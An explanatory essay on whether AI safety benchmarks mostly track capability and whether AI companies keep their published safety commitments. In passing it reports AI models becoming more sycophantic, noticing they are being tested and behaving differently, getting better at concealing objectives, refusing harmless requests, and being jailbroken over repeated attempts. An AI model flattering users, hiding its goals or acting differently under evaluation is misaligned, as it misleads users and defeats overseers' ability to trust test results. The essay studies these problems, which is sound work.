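(The two calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on a general knowledge test instead of with the capabilities score.)

Voters in Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and pick the better one. They tend to prefer answers from more capable chatbots. Chatbot Arena may not look like a safety test, but Ren and colleagues included it because many labs treat alignment with human preferences as safety research. Their conclusion that around half of safety benchmarks mostly track capability depends on choices like this about what to count as a safety benchmark.

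The ethics results suggest a difference between what models know and how they behave. More capable models were better at recognising what most people consider wrong, but they were also more likely to repeat users' opinions back to them. A company could therefore report excellent results on moral knowledge for a model that had become more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measurement, because they found that plausible arguments poorly predicted which test scores would correlate with capability.

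Calibration is a good example, because the Brier score and RMS calibration error both sound like measures of it but give nearly opposite results. A well-calibrated model that says it is 70% sure is right 70% of the time. Suppose one model always claims to be 60% sure and is right 60% of the time, while another always claims to be 99% sure and is right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. But the Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 for the first and about 0.10 for the second. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so the second model's accuracy outweighs its overconfidence. RMS calibration error leaves out the second term, so the first model scores better on it.

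Older robustness tests such as ANLI use questions that earlier, much weaker models got wrong, so a model can score better on them just by being more capable. Newer tests use jailbreaks, which more capable chat models were slightly worse at resisting.

WMDP consists of questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone cause mass harm. A model gets a high safety score by answering them wrong, so capable models do badly. A company can't improve this score by building a bigger model, but a weak model will look safe even without safeguards.

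### How much do the correlations prove?

The study shows how a company could misrepresent progress, but it doesn't show that any particular company did so. Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind mistakenly treated one version of BBQ as a safety measure. In that version, the text supplies the answer, and scores have a 76.8% correlation with capability. They give no evidence that Google DeepMind meant to mislead anyone. They also assert that companies often safetywash for the sake of appearances, but they did not investigate how any company chose its tests.

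A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. Someone who asks a chatbot about medicine is better off if it rejects misconceptions, whatever the reason. The correlation affects who should get the credit and where researchers should put their effort. Ren and colleagues point out that if ordinary progress will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers may do more good by working on one that it won't fix.

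Safety work may also cause some of the high correlations. Developers that can afford to train the most capable models can probably also afford the most safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if capability itself did nothing for safety. Results from base models, which developers have not yet trained to chat or refuse requests, help to test this. TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation with capability among 27 base models, so later safety training can't explain most of that result. For human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% among base models but only −31.4% among chat models, which suggests that training after the base stage does affect that correlation.

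A low correlation with capability doesn't make a test good. If Pellam scored its models by rolling dice, the scores wouldn't correlate with capability either. Ren and colleagues say clearly that a low correlation doesn't indicate a benchmark's quality, but a company could easily quote one as though it did.

Finally, a more capable model may also have a real safety improvement, as with Hendrycks and Mazeika's model C. A correlation across 26 models can't show whether a particular release has one. Comparing the release with other models of about the same ability is a better test. In the invented example, model C has a capabilities score of 0.4 and a truthfulness score of 55. If a new model with the same capabilities score got 75 on truthfulness, general ability would not explain the extra 20 points, and the developer could reasonably claim some credit for them.

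The main study also left out closed models such as OpenAI's, partly because the method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer. The models it tested date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's. More recent studies cover some closed models and newer releases.

### Do safety tests agree with one another?

Two tests that both measure safety should rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what each claims to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, and dropped eight that gave unreliable rankings.

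Tests of the same ability mostly ranked the models in similar orders, but tests with the same safety label often didn't. Some pairs of bias tests or refusal tests produced nearly unrelated or even opposite rankings. On average, the correlation between tests with the same label was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. The gap was larger among models released since October 2024 than among older ones, so the problem isn't limited to older, weaker models.

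Desai and colleagues also found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated somewhat more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other kinds of safety. This result, from a newer and more varied set of models, supports Ren and colleagues' findings. For instance, accuracy on the bias test BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of sexist bias or because of poor reading comprehension.

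Companies still report that score. By Desai and colleagues' count, BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported for OpenAI's GPT-5 and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A reader of those reports learns less about bias than the label suggests. The companies may have chosen BBQ simply because everyone else uses it.

Two sound safety tests can give different results. Desai and colleagues compare safety with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies and which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. Similarly, a model may be fair to women but unfair to old people, so a good test of gender bias and a good test of age bias would give different results. A company that reports only one of them can't claim to have measured bias in general.

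The same problem affects tests of agents, which are models that act by using tools such as email or a web browser. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four such tests. They measured how closely the tests' rankings of the models agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. The result was 0.10, while four random rankings would average 0.25, so a developer could have learned almost nothing about one test's ranking from the other three.

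*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at four agent tests, using up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, has 571 records of what agents did, and the model has to judge whether each record is unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 out of 1, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe and the scoring rule (F1) gives no direct credit for recognising harmless ones. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

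They also found that the link with capability depended on how the same answers were scored. On R-Judge, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.76 for the official score, but 0.16 for the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless. A company that wanted its safety score to look independent of capability could report that share instead of the official score.

Small samples were just as misleading. Across 18 models, scores on recognising harmless records had almost no correlation (0.02) with scores on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. In an early group of seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looks like a trade-off between the two.

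One encouraging result suggests that some safety tests measure something real that isn't just capability. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests measure willingness to help with harm, so this is not evidence about safety in general.

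Even a test that measures something real may cover only a small part of safety. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified them by hand, so the exact counts are approximate:

- 81% test only for known risks that their designers specified in advance.
- 79% rely mainly or only on the proportion of answers that pass or fail. Just 36 of the 210 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.
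- 68% use single exchanges, although people often lead a chatbot towards something harmful over a long conversation.
- 34% state which risks they leave out.

Yu and colleagues also show why a pass rate is a poor guide to how often harm occurs. An older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Requests for sexual content are also far more common in real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are suggests that the model would wrongly comply with a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries, and with a request for sexual content about once in 110. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its own inputs.) Severity matters too, because the rarer failure may still be the worse one.

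### X-risk sheets

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a partial remedy called the "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire for researchers who say their paper reduces existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The researchers have to explain how the work would help and give evidence that it does more than make models more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended measuring how a new method affects both a safety score and general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images.

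One critic compared the sheets to the safety questionnaires that psychology students fill in before running a study. In the critic's experience, most students did what they already wanted to do and, just before the deadline, bent their answers to fit. The critic also thought that researchers could make a far-fetched case that nearly any AI paper reduces existential risk. If the sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel they had to say something, which would increase safety washing.

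A supporter who worked for Hendrycks agreed that people would exploit the sheets, but thought people were more likely to exploit vagueness and social influence. A sheet commits researchers to a single written argument that anyone can attack, so they can't tell each funder a different story about why their work matters for safety. The supporter wanted to require sheets only for papers presented as safety work or used to seek safety funding.

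The supporter is probably right that a bad argument is better written down than made in conversation. But writing it down helps only if somebody reads the sheet and can reject the paper or grant application. Otherwise the sheet becomes the kind of policy Meyer and Rowan described, which everyone adopts without anyone checking it.

Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark come with its capabilities correlation. This seems more promising than relying on explanations, because numbers are harder to manipulate. Researchers could still skew the correlation by choosing a convenient set of models or scoring rule, though a standard list of models would make this more difficult.

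### Reading a safety score in a system card

Most readers can't compute a correlation across dozens of models, but they can ask some simpler questions about a score:

- What does a question on the test look like? If a well-read person with bad intentions would get it right, the test probably measures knowledge.
- How do equally capable models score? Comparing a new model only with its weaker predecessor shows that something improved, but not whether safety work was the reason.
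- Could a useless model do well? On AgentHarm, an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails counts as safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues gave it, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer, which on this test looks like safe ignorance. Refusing is a real protection, but it lasts only as long as nobody finds a way around it. The card should also say how often the model refuses harmless requests.
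- Did the company report the same tests last time? If a test has disappeared, the new model may have done badly on it, or the test may have become too easy to be informative. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks could no longer separate the best models well.
- How many tries did the attackers get? If each attempt to get around the safeguards has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Ulurmak and Kurban want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance and report it.
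- Could the model tell that it was taking a test? According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly can, and may then behave differently than they would with real users.

A company could answer the second question in a sentence or two. Pellam, for example, could write: "Our new model scores 71% on this truthfulness test, up from 42%. Other models of similar general ability score between 68% and 74%, and we did no specific work on truthfulness."

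## Do companies keep the safety promises they publish?

To check a promise, an outsider needs its wording, its date and some record of what the company did afterwards. The record is usually the hardest of these to get, and the largest studies have relied mainly on what the companies chose to publish.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments about AI to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well these 16 companies could show that they had kept the commitments by the end of 2024.

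The three pages of commitments include no criteria for judging whether a company has kept them. Wang and colleagues therefore split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, and wrote a criterion for each. One indicator is whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. To pass, a company had to name such a team and document that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

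Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each, and recorded a source and a quotation for each score. They accepted only material that the company itself had published, and ignored leaks and journalism. A zero therefore means only that they found insufficient evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise.

The two researchers agreed 76% of the time and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. The 76% overstates how consistent their judgments were, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

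OpenAI scored highest, satisfying 25 of the 30 indicators (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon and Meta 67% each, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. The average was 53%.

| Commitment | Average | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither pass automatically |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 report what their models can do |
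| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share it with the government |
| Attack their own models to find dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every kind of risk listed |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand AI |
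| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief who copies them has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. The paper gives two averages for the commitment to protect weights because Palantir scores zero in the text and full marks in the table. The commitment ranks last with either average, partly because the White House asked all 16 companies for the same things, even though some of them hardly develop models of their own.

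The best result is also partly due to the scoring method. Half the companies made no audio or images, so they automatically got all four points for marking them. Cohere, for instance, satisfied 13 of the 30 indicators (43%), but excluding those four, it would have 9 out of 26 (35%).

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. The forum publishes advice on keeping such commitments, which may have helped. But its six members are also among the largest developers, and the commitments suited large developers best.

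The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything. For example, every company reports what its models can do, but it would have done so anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publicly report, about six months after making such promises, what they did for each one and whether they would have done it anyway.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies, about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts on AI and governance graded nine companies in six areas, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). Anthropic led in five of those areas. Axios reported that its overall grade was a C+.

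In the 2025 editions, the institute's staff collected evidence from public documents and a questionnaire, and outside experts gave letter grades. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. One of the six areas, "existential safety", covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI much more capable than people. No company got better than a D in that area, and the industry failed on such threats again in 2026, according to AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026).

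These grades and the White House study measure different things. The reviewers judge whether a company does enough, so a company that promised very little could keep its word and still fail. Anthropic came first in the same edition in which reviewers found that it had weakened its promise to pause. The institute also wants AI development to slow down, and the areas it chose to grade reflect that. A reader who thinks superintelligence is far off could reasonably give less weight to the grades for existential safety.

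A company may also keep a promise that allows more than people expected. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a girls' school in Iran that killed around 120 pupils. According to Krishan, Amodei said he didn't know how the system had been used, but that even its use in the strike would not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

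### Do scorecards measure conduct?

Companies object that scorecards reward them for publishing rather than for being careful. When the Future of Life Institute released its July 2025 grades, Google DeepMind replied that the grades left out some of its safety work. Wang and colleagues concede a similar point, since only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to report publicly, and the companies never promised to publish proof that they were keeping the others.

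The objection is strongest for security, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help anyone trying to steal them. Even there, at least one company published enough to pass each indicator, so companies don't need to stay completely silent. The objection is much weaker for rewards to people who report flaws, since a reward nobody has heard of won't attract reports.

Scorecards can also overstate how well companies keep their promises. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a step in the right direction even if it did the opposite elsewhere. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

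A study of published documents will also miss anything a company would prefer to keep quiet. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the "Hugging Face hack", which involved OpenAI's models and a site where developers share AI software. The newspaper had seen company emails. Nobody could have learned about the ignored concerns from OpenAI's website, and OpenAI had the highest score in the White House study.

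Asking the companies directly doesn't help much. In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each commitment, and six replied. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with hers. But both studies relied on what the companies said about themselves, so the agreement is less reassuring than it would be if either study had involved an inspection.

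Companies' own claims to have kept their promises also need checking. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues didn't accept this because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce took credit for a reward programme that didn't clearly cover its AI systems.

So the objection is fair in that a score of 83% shouldn't be read as "keeps 83% of its promises". But that doesn't justify ignoring the scores, because a company that dislikes its score can often raise it by publishing evidence it already has.

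### OpenAI's 20%

Some promises are specific enough to track individually. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem. Alignment researchers need a lot of compute, or computing power.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

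OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups. After several US senators asked about the pledge that summer, Altman restated it as a commitment of "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts" across the whole company, and OpenAI said it had never meant the pledge for only one team.

Critics think OpenAI broke the promise and then rewrote it. The original announcement gives OpenAI a partial defence, because it said that many teams would contribute. But those teams were supposed to help control superintelligence, and "safety efforts" is a broader term that could include stopping a chatbot from insulting people.

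The amount changed as well as the purpose. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and has 1,000 today. OpenAI would set aside 20 units under the original promise, or 2% of the current total, but could set aside 200 under Altman's version. Altman's version might therefore be more generous, although OpenAI could also satisfy it much more easily with work it would do anyway.

The team very likely got less than most readers of the announcement would have expected. It is less certain that OpenAI broke the literal promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and OpenAI never said how much computing power it had at the start. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing that figure and how much computing power it has used on the problem since.

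### If a rival is reckless

OpenAI's first safety framework, in December 2023, allowed the company to release only models rated "medium" risk or below after safeguards were in place. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI said it would make the adjustment only if it first confirmed that the danger had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, concluded that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards "more protective".

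The argument for the clause is sensible. If a rival's chatbot already tells anyone how to make a certain weapon, blocking the same answer in ChatGPT will stop few people and will make ChatGPT less useful to some honest scientists. Critics reply that the clause lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone.

The condition about staying more protective only partly answers them. Suppose Pellam blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a reckless rival blocks 60%. Pellam could drop to 80% and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with the same clause could then settle at 70%. Both would have kept their promises, but safeguards overall would be weaker than before.

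The same criticism applies to Anthropic. By October 2024, its policy included a note that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that if it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

Both clauses are better than unwritten intentions to do the same thing, because readers know about them in advance. They also make the rest of the framework conditional, and a company should say so when it describes the framework to legislators or customers.

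### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with something much weaker. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still delay development if it thought the danger was serious and it had a significant lead over its rivals. But it argues that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

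Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic had other reasons. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it thought one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements without government help.

Many critics saw this as giving up the policy's central promise just as it might have begun to matter. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Time he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

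The revision also added some duties. Anthropic says on its voluntary commitments page that it publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, explaining its decisions about whether to continue developing and releasing them. Its board receives these reports, and independent outsiders can review them. Outsiders can also check whether a report appeared on time, whereas they had no similar way to check a promise to pause, because a pause might never be needed.

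Anthropic announced the change openly and gave an interview about it. But on its commitments page, Anthropic says only that it updated the policy "to reflect our current understanding of AI". Someone who relied on that sentence would not learn that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause.

The same page describes a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses to comply with California's SB 53 and other rules. The scaling policy remains voluntary, so readers judging a promise need to know which document contains it.

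An earlier, smaller revision looks worse in its timing. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to that model. The standard no longer covered some employees with access to the systems that handle the model's weights. Anthropic recorded the change in its list of revisions. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, pointed out that the company had weakened the rule just before it had to meet it.

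### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework has been conditional on other companies' behaviour since at least February 2025. In that version, the company said it might adopt the protocols only if others across the field adopted similar ones. It argued that some safeguards do society much less good when only one company uses them. Anthropic made much the same argument a year later.

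Google also kept one promise late. In the White House commitments, it agreed to publish a report on every significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, then published a short report about three weeks later. It said the first release was experimental. That explanation may be sincere, but the public was already using the model, and a safety report is most useful before release.

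Meta's published position on open-sourcing its models has become more cautious. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay calling open-source AI, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, "the path forward". A year later, citing his concerns about superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Keeping the best models private also keeps them from competitors, which is another plausible reason for the change. Meta's position on pausing, like those of its main rivals, has become less cautious.

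xAI wasn't among the 16 companies in the White House study, but it did sign a set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These required it to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. It produced a draft on time that applied only to unspecified future models, and said it would issue an updated version within three months. The Midas Project noticed when that deadline passed. xAI published its final framework in August 2025, more than three months late. By then it had already released Grok 4, its most powerful model at the time, without a system card.

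xAI's failures are the easiest of these to establish, because it gave a date. Companies that give no dates are harder to catch, but that is hardly to their credit.

### Has a company learned something or backed down?

NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes companies as quietly backing away from safety protocols. Some probably are, but a company that never revised a framework from 2023 would be ignoring years of research, so a revision alone is weak evidence that a company is backing away.

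A company's reason for dropping a safety test counts as learning if the company has found out something about the danger or the safeguards. Suppose Pellam drops a test because its researchers have discovered that dangerous and harmless models get the same scores. If it publishes the comparison, outsiders can see that the test was useless. If Pellam drops the test because a rival has caught up, it has found out only that running the test puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

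So a good question is whether the company would have made the same change if the old rule had cost it nothing. Outsiders can't observe this directly, but some things they can observe are relevant:

- whether the company gives evidence that it didn't have when it made the promise
- whether it makes the change long before the rule would apply, or just before a release
- whether some of its revisions make the rules stricter
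- whether it replaces the old promise with one that people can check equally well

By this standard, Anthropic's February revision is mixed. Finding that tests give unclear results counts as learning, and perhaps so does realising that one company can't provide the strictest security. But unclear results could equally have justified more caution, such as pausing unless the results were clearly reassuring. The argument about competitors is about what Anthropic would lose by keeping the promise, and it had competitors in 2023 too. Competition was an obvious reason to doubt that Anthropic would ever pause, which is why the promise impressed people.

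Anthropic's May 2025 change to its security rule looks more like a retreat because of its timing. OpenAI's new account of its 20% pledge does too, because it came after the complaints and OpenAI gave no new evidence about how much computing power alignment research needs. OpenAI's clause about rivals is harder to classify, because much depends on whether and how OpenAI uses it.

A company can still be right to drop a safety promise. If Kaplan is correct that a lone pause would help nobody, keeping the promise would have been a mistake. But in that case the company should not have made it, and it benefited from the resulting trust for more than two years. It should at least expect people to trust its next promise less.

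### The White House accord

The companies' next promises came in the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not.

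The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls" and give staff enough power to act on them. They also promised to hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls worked, and to form a board committee to study the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

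Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). No one announced a way to enforce it. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and its text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

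At first the promises had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column below is an assessment of what outsiders could check.

| Promise | Deadline | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company names a team, but not whether managers listen to it |
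| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Who the auditor is and what else it does for the company, if the company says |
| Announce a plan and timetable for safety controls | 31 December 2026 | The plan, and later whether the company kept to it |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
| Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether it met, if the company says |

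The dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, and the word "aim" means a company could skip the board meeting without breaking its promise. The order is also odd, because companies are to hire auditors a month before the standards for those auditors are due. A board committee that meets by 31 January will probably have little to review except whether the standards exist.

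The auditors' job isn't clear either. In September they were supposed to judge whether a company's controls worked. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the December statement has companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". A firm that is good at checking a company's procedures may be bad at testing its models, because the two tasks take different skills.

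Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls and ask it to look at only a few of them. A favourable report would then fulfil the promise but give the public almost no information. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules about who can do them, but anyone can check that the accord leaves these points out.

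The accord also asks the same of very different companies, which Wang and colleagues identified as a mistake in the 2023 commitments. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and it isn't obvious that its controls should resemble OpenAI's. Wang and colleagues also recommended specifying in advance what evidence would show that a company had kept its promise. A single page from each company by February, naming its auditor and listing what the auditor may examine and publish, would do much to meet that recommendation.

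### A standards body run by the industry

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a body to set standards for the most advanced AI, which OpenAI confirmed in mid-September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed an American-led organisation that would test advanced models before their release. It would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which sets rules for stockbrokers.

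*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they are now going ahead without the government and hope to start the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The comparison with FINRA is misleading because an AI company that fails a test run by a body it joined voluntarily could leave. FINRA is a private organisation, but the US securities regulator supervises it, and most stockbrokers have to belong to it by law. It can fine them or expel them from the business. An AI company that left a voluntary body would do some damage to its reputation. That might deter a company that sells mainly to cautious businesses from leaving, but probably not one about to overtake its rivals.

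Other proposals that month had the same weakness. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but they would also learn a lot about each other's products. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing won't change companies' behaviour without other measures. She wanted agreed ways of measuring safety, a duty to fix the problems testers find, and channels for telling outsiders about failed tests.

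Until the new body exists, outsiders can check only whether it opens on time. Once it opens, its founding rules should show whether the companies choose its leaders, whether it can delay a release and whether it must publish failures. If it approves every model its founders submit in the first year, the models may all be safe or the standards may be too low, and the public will need the test results to tell which.

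## Is warning of danger a sales pitch?

Safety washing usually makes a product sound safe, but some critics think AI companies also profit from making their products sound dangerous. A warning may persuade people that the company is unusually careful, which can also be misleading.

In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026), published a few days after Amodei called for slower progress, the journalist Judd Legum described Amodei's proposals as "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. Legum also noted that American companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres while Chinese rivals offered many of the same capabilities for a fraction of the price. So the companies had a reason to want government help, but this doesn't show that they issued the warnings for that reason.

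Critics make three arguments that are easy to confuse: warnings attract customers and investors, they lead to rules that hurt smaller rivals, and they distract people from present harms.

### Danger as advertising

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects all three arguments but summarises the first well, as the claim that if AI is smart enough to kill everyone, it must be smart enough for your business.

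The best example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic said Mythos was too good at hacking to release publicly, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could fix their own software first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that foreign governments and businesses panicked and clamoured for access. Most advertising campaigns create less demand than that. Two months later Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public.

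But these customers wanted Mythos because it could find flaws that experts had missed for decades. If it couldn't, they would have found out soon after trying it. Some warnings are also bad advertising. Anthropic told investors that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, and while a bank may want a very capable model, it doesn't want one that does this.

The claim that warnings attract investors has less support. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction increases investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the worry came afterward. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, but critics could refute the finding by producing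 evidence that such talk does increase investment.

Many warnings are also older than the companies. Alexander links to a record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't yet work in technology.

Others who give such warnings have nothing to sell. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that year and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also says Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had no affiliation with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak freely.

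The survey may overstate the worry if anxious researchers were more willing to answer, and it can't show that the danger is real. But its results make it hard to believe that companies invented the fear to sell chatbots. Amodei's early warnings are good evidence that he is sincere, though sincere warnings can also be good for business.

Ben Thompson reached roughly that conclusion in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026). He sympathises with people who call Anthropic's warnings "scare-mongering for the sake of marketing", but thinks the company believes them. He is struck by how often its safety policies suit its business. When it released Fable, for example, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days to catch attempts to get around the safeguards. It said it would not train models on the data, but Thompson expects it eventually will. Anthropic says the policy has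 hurt it with customers, which may also be true.

### Rules that hurt smaller rivals

Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its biggest companies, gets the government to regulate in its favour. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Legum quotes the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who thinks Anthropic and OpenAI want the government to ban competing open-source models in the name of safety. Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more consolidated.

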